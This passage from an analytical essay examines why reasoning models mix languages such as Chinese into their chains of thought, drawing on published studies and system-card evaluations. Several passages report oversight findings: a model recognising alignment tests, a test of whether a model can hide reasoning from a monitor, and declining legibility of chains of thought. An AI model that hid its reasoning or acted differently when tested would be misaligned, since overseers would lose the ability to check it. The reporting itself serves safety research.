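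Wang and colleagues came closer to o1's situation by controlling the script of the reasoning, blocking all tokens outside a chosen script until the model began its answer. Reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi questions by 44% to 115%, depending on the model, while reasoning in Chinese characters notably lowered accuracy on English questions. Forcing a whole chain of thought into Chinese is much cruder than letting a model use Chinese for one paragraph, but the result doesn't support the idea that these models reason better about English questions in Chinese.

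Lin and Jurgens found no significant link between the density of switching and accuracy in the CORE traces. A later set of 80,532 responses did show a link. The responses came from three models and 120 retrained variants of them, answering questions in seven languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and a more even balance of languages with correct ones. Reasoning mainly in English was more strongly associated with correct answers, with odds about 1.5 times those for reasoning mainly in the question's language. These are correlations, and a model may switch more because it is already struggling. Li and colleagues saw QwQ-32B-Preview change language completely when it got stuck, and it often still failed.

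Wang and colleagues also looked for a preferred language inside the models, which bears on Raj Mehta's claim that o1's concepts are not tied to any language. A model computes each token in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into a token. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the intermediate layers' results in the same way. On Hindi questions, the Llama model's intermediate layers mostly gave tokens in Latin script, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final layers. The share of Latin script rose with the difficulty of the questions, both in the layers and in the written reasoning.

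A purely language-neutral model would be unlikely to lean towards English in this way, although the lens has to express every pattern as some token and may make a neutral concept look English. If o1 had the same lean, it would have been more likely to reason in English and less likely to reason in Chinese.

### Tokens saved by other languages

Switching languages can save a few tokens. Li and colleagues noticed QwQ-32B-Preview using the English word "undefined" in a Chinese passage about division by zero. The word is one token, while its Chinese equivalents, 无意义 and 未定义, are two each, so switching to English saved a token.

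The best measurements of whole chains of thought are in *EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025). The researchers gave R1 mathematics problems in English and told it to reason in another language. It used 21% fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, 28% fewer in Arabic and 44% fewer in Korean. The reduction averaged only about 8% in Hindi and Turkish, and on some problem sets those languages took more tokens than English. Reasoning in Chinese was slightly less accurate. The chance that at least one of four attempts was both correct and in Chinese was about 5% lower than the equivalent for English.

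The savings remained after GPT-4o had translated the reasoning into English. Ahuja and colleagues took this to mean that R1 had reasoned more briefly, not just written the same steps in a more compact language, but a model may also shorten a long text when translating it. A saving of 21% is far larger than OpenAI's sample greeting would suggest, which makes part of Paul's token explanation plausible again. It also weakens the argument against Persian based on that greeting, though Ahuja and colleagues didn't test Persian.

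In other measurements, Chinese did not always take fewer tokens than English. When Li and colleagues varied the language of the question, QwQ-32B-Preview used 39% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English on the Gaokao problems, 6% fewer on the 500 mathematics problems, and 65% more on 30 hard competition problems. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covered 43 languages, Anthropic's Claude used the fewest tokens in English.

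Using fewer tokens could affect training if attempts had a length limit, as R1-Zero's did. DeepSeek cut off its attempts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit, after which both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had presumably cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. None of these experiments shows that such a limit made a model switch languages, and in the experiment where R1 saved tokens by using Chinese, it had been told to use that language. If token savings decided the language, R1's figures would also favor Korean well over Chinese, but Korean is not among the languages that o1's users named.

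## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed since, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains the clearest measurement of language mixing in an OpenAI model. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model released 14 months after the full o1. The card reports how much of the model's reasoning was in a non-Latin script, but gives no cause for the mixing.

### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning

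Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage. When it tested o1 in 2024, it had to ask the model for summaries of its reasoning, but this time it reported on the reasoning tokens themselves. It found that 0.55% of them were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%). The rate for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

A summariser writing in the wrong language can't explain these figures. They make it more plausible that o1's Chinese also came from its chain of thought, since a later OpenAI model mixed scripts in its reasoning, but they don't prove it.

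Apollo found that the foreign words in otherwise English reasoning often made sense as substitutes, which suggests that they were competing with English words of the same meaning. When an English word is the most likely next token, its Chinese equivalent may also have a small probability, and reinforcement learning can raise that probability, as it did in some open models. If this explanation is right, foreign words should appear in sound reasoning without making the answers worse.

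But Apollo also found that the words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which suggests that they are a symptom of failing reasoning. A model that has just written the same sentence ten times is continuing a text unlike most of its training data. Its predictions may become less reliable, and it may produce tokens that would normally be very unlikely. If this explanation is right, wrong answers should often accompany the foreign words. But a stray foreign word could also help disrupt the reasoning, or a hard problem could cause both the loop and the foreign word.

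Both accounts may be right about different passages. Weighing them would require knowing what share of the foreign words fell inside loops and how often the runs containing them failed, but OpenAI published neither figure. The pattern also differs somewhat from the one reported for o1. A LessWrong commenter remembered whole foreign-language paragraphs in o1's visible reasoning, whereas Apollo described foreign words inside English text.

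### What a count by script misses

Counting by script is simple because a program only has to check each character's writing system. It detects Chinese, Japanese and Persian, but misses the French and German that users of o1-preview reported, because those languages use the Latin alphabet, as English does. The count may also include Greek letters in formulas, unless Apollo removed them. The published figure doesn't separate the scripts, so it doesn't show whether Chinese was the most common, as it seemed to be in o1.

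An average share of tokens also doesn't show how the foreign text is spread out. A rate of 0.55% could mean a few foreign words in every chain of thought, or long foreign passages in one chain out of twenty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, Apollo reported "multilingual reasoning anomalies" in 29.5% of samples from GPT-5.3-Codex, where a sample is one run of the model on a test. If both figures describe the same runs, and the affected runs were about as long as the others, roughly 1.9% of the tokens in the affected runs were foreign. This estimate is rough because the card doesn't define an anomaly.

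The 29.5% is surprisingly high compared with the results from open models. Li and colleagues found that none of the seven models they compared switched languages on more than 0.6% of English mathematics questions. However, they looked only for switches between English and Chinese, and they used greedy decoding, which hides rare switches. Apollo's samples also came from tests for deception and sabotage, not from mathematics questions. Still, a model that reasons mostly in English can evidently mix languages, and the low rates in open models are a poor guide to what an OpenAI model might do.

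### The sharp fall in GPT-5.4

Apollo found anomalies in 0.5% of samples from GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model. This is a share of samples, so its closeness to the 0.55% of tokens is a coincidence. The rate fell by a factor of about 59 between the two models, and OpenAI didn't say why.

Factors common to all these OpenAI models don't easily explain such a large rise and fall within months. If a Chinese word saved a token for GPT-5.3-Codex, it presumably saved one for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 too, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer. Likewise, any Chinese text in the general training data they shared would presumably have affected all of them. The cause, or at least the part of it that made the difference, is more likely something OpenAI changed from model to model, such as the reasoning data, the rewards or the mix of tasks.

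Training on programming is an obvious possible cause of GPT-5.3-Codex's high rate of non-Latin tokens, but testing this would require the same figure for GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model. Apollo evaluated that model too, but OpenAI published only its sabotage score and not its rate of non-Latin tokens. A high rate would suggest that the coding models' training was the cause, while a rate as low as GPT-5's would point to something new in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did say that, during reinforcement learning, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits to the code and rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving them alone. That reward depends on what the model does to the files, not on the language it reasons in.

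The GPT-5.4 card is also relevant to Ted Xiao's suspicion that o1 learned its Chinese from hired experts. OpenAI didn't mention labellers when it described o1's data, but it lists material that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the data for GPT-5.4. This supports Xiao's premise that people write some of the training material, though OpenAI doesn't say where they live or what language they write in. Such material need not cause much language mixing, since GPT-5.4 was trained on it and hardly mixed languages.

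OpenAI might have deliberately suppressed the mixing in GPT-5.4 with a language consistency reward like DeepSeek's, but a remark about a later model makes this somewhat less likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company was fairly confident there were "no significant direct CoT [chain of thought] grading pressures" in that model's training. A reward for writing the chain of thought in English would be such a pressure. The remark also fits OpenAI's stated policy for o1's chain of thought. If OpenAI kept to this policy throughout, it has left the language of its models' reasoning largely to chance, and the rate of mixing could rise or fall as a side effect of other changes. But the remark covers only Astra, and OpenAI may have treated GPT-5.4 differently.

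### No comparable figure in later reports

Apollo's results for the next three main releases don't include a count of foreign words. The most likely place for one was OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), because Apollo compared GPT-5.5 directly with versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo examined the reasoning closely enough to report that 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed awareness of being in an alignment test. It may have found too little language mixing to report, or it may not have looked.

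Apollo's part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the next release, has no language figure, and the reason is more practical. OpenAI later disclosed that Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, did have full access to Sol's reasoning, but its published findings concern sabotage, cheating and monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo had three days and could see the chain of thought on only two of them, so counting scripts was probably not a priority.

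These gaps make it impossible to say whether GPT-5.3-Codex was an isolated case. Three of the four models with a published rate mixed scripts very little, though, which is some reason to think GPT-5.3-Codex was unusual.

### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Language mixing is also becoming harder to observe, because newer models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, tended to produce shorter and less informative chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that more of them were empty or nearly empty. A lower count of foreign words in Astra's reasoning could therefore simply reflect that it wrote less. A fair comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex would need chains of similar length, which OpenAI used when it compared how easily a second model could detect misbehaviour from Astra's and Sol's reasoning.

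Astra can write less partly because it needs less written working to solve problems. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed them no written working. It estimated how long a problem could take a person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI had earlier reported 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

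The words in a chain of thought may contribute little to the answer, which bears on the claim that o1 was "thinking" in Chinese. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. A Chinese sentence in a model's reasoning on an easy question may likewise have nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

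OpenAI got a different result with harder mathematics problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. It asked Astra to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve some, but a monitor that saw all its output and actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. On problems this hard, Astra does seem to do part of its reasoning in the text it writes. o1 was a much weaker model and presumably needed to write out its reasoning on easier problems too, so a foreign-language passage in the middle of a hard problem was probably part of that reasoning.

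When Astra does write out its reasoning, the English is often clipped. The institute found its style more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases, although it could generally follow the reasoning. Even GPT-5.5 wrote sentences such as "Need follow weird instruction" in a chain of thought that OpenAI published. Reasoning can drift away from ordinary prose while staying in English, as it did when o1 wrote "disclaim synergy". Foreign words may be another result of this drift, which is likely to go further when nobody grades the chain of thought for readability.

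The institute also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task. Rishab Jain's conversation with o1 pro was at least five messages long when the Chinese appeared. One conversation with a different model proves nothing, but conversation length would be worth recording in any future count of such cases.

Users see only summaries of the reasoning, so they are less able than the testers to notice language switches. When the institute used Astra through OpenAI's API, even the summaries were often missing, with up to 80% absent on long simulated hacking tasks.

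In one respect, Astra would make it easier to test whether switching languages helps, because it follows instructions about how to write its chain of thought more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's examples of these instructions include alternating capital and small letters, but not keeping to one language. If Astra follows an instruction to reason in Chinese equally well, OpenAI could give it the same problems with and without that instruction and compare the answers.

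OpenAI could look for the cause of language mixing the same way it investigated this new ability. The company measured the ability at different points in training and found that it grew during reinforcement learning. It was fairly confident that neither direct grading of the chain nor a change in the model's architecture was responsible. For language mixing, OpenAI could count foreign words in versions of a model saved at each stage of training, find the stage at which they became common, and repeat that stage without the suspected data or reward. If foreign words then stayed rare, it would have found a cause. The published count for GPT-5.3-Codex covers only one near-final version, so it can't show when the mixing began.
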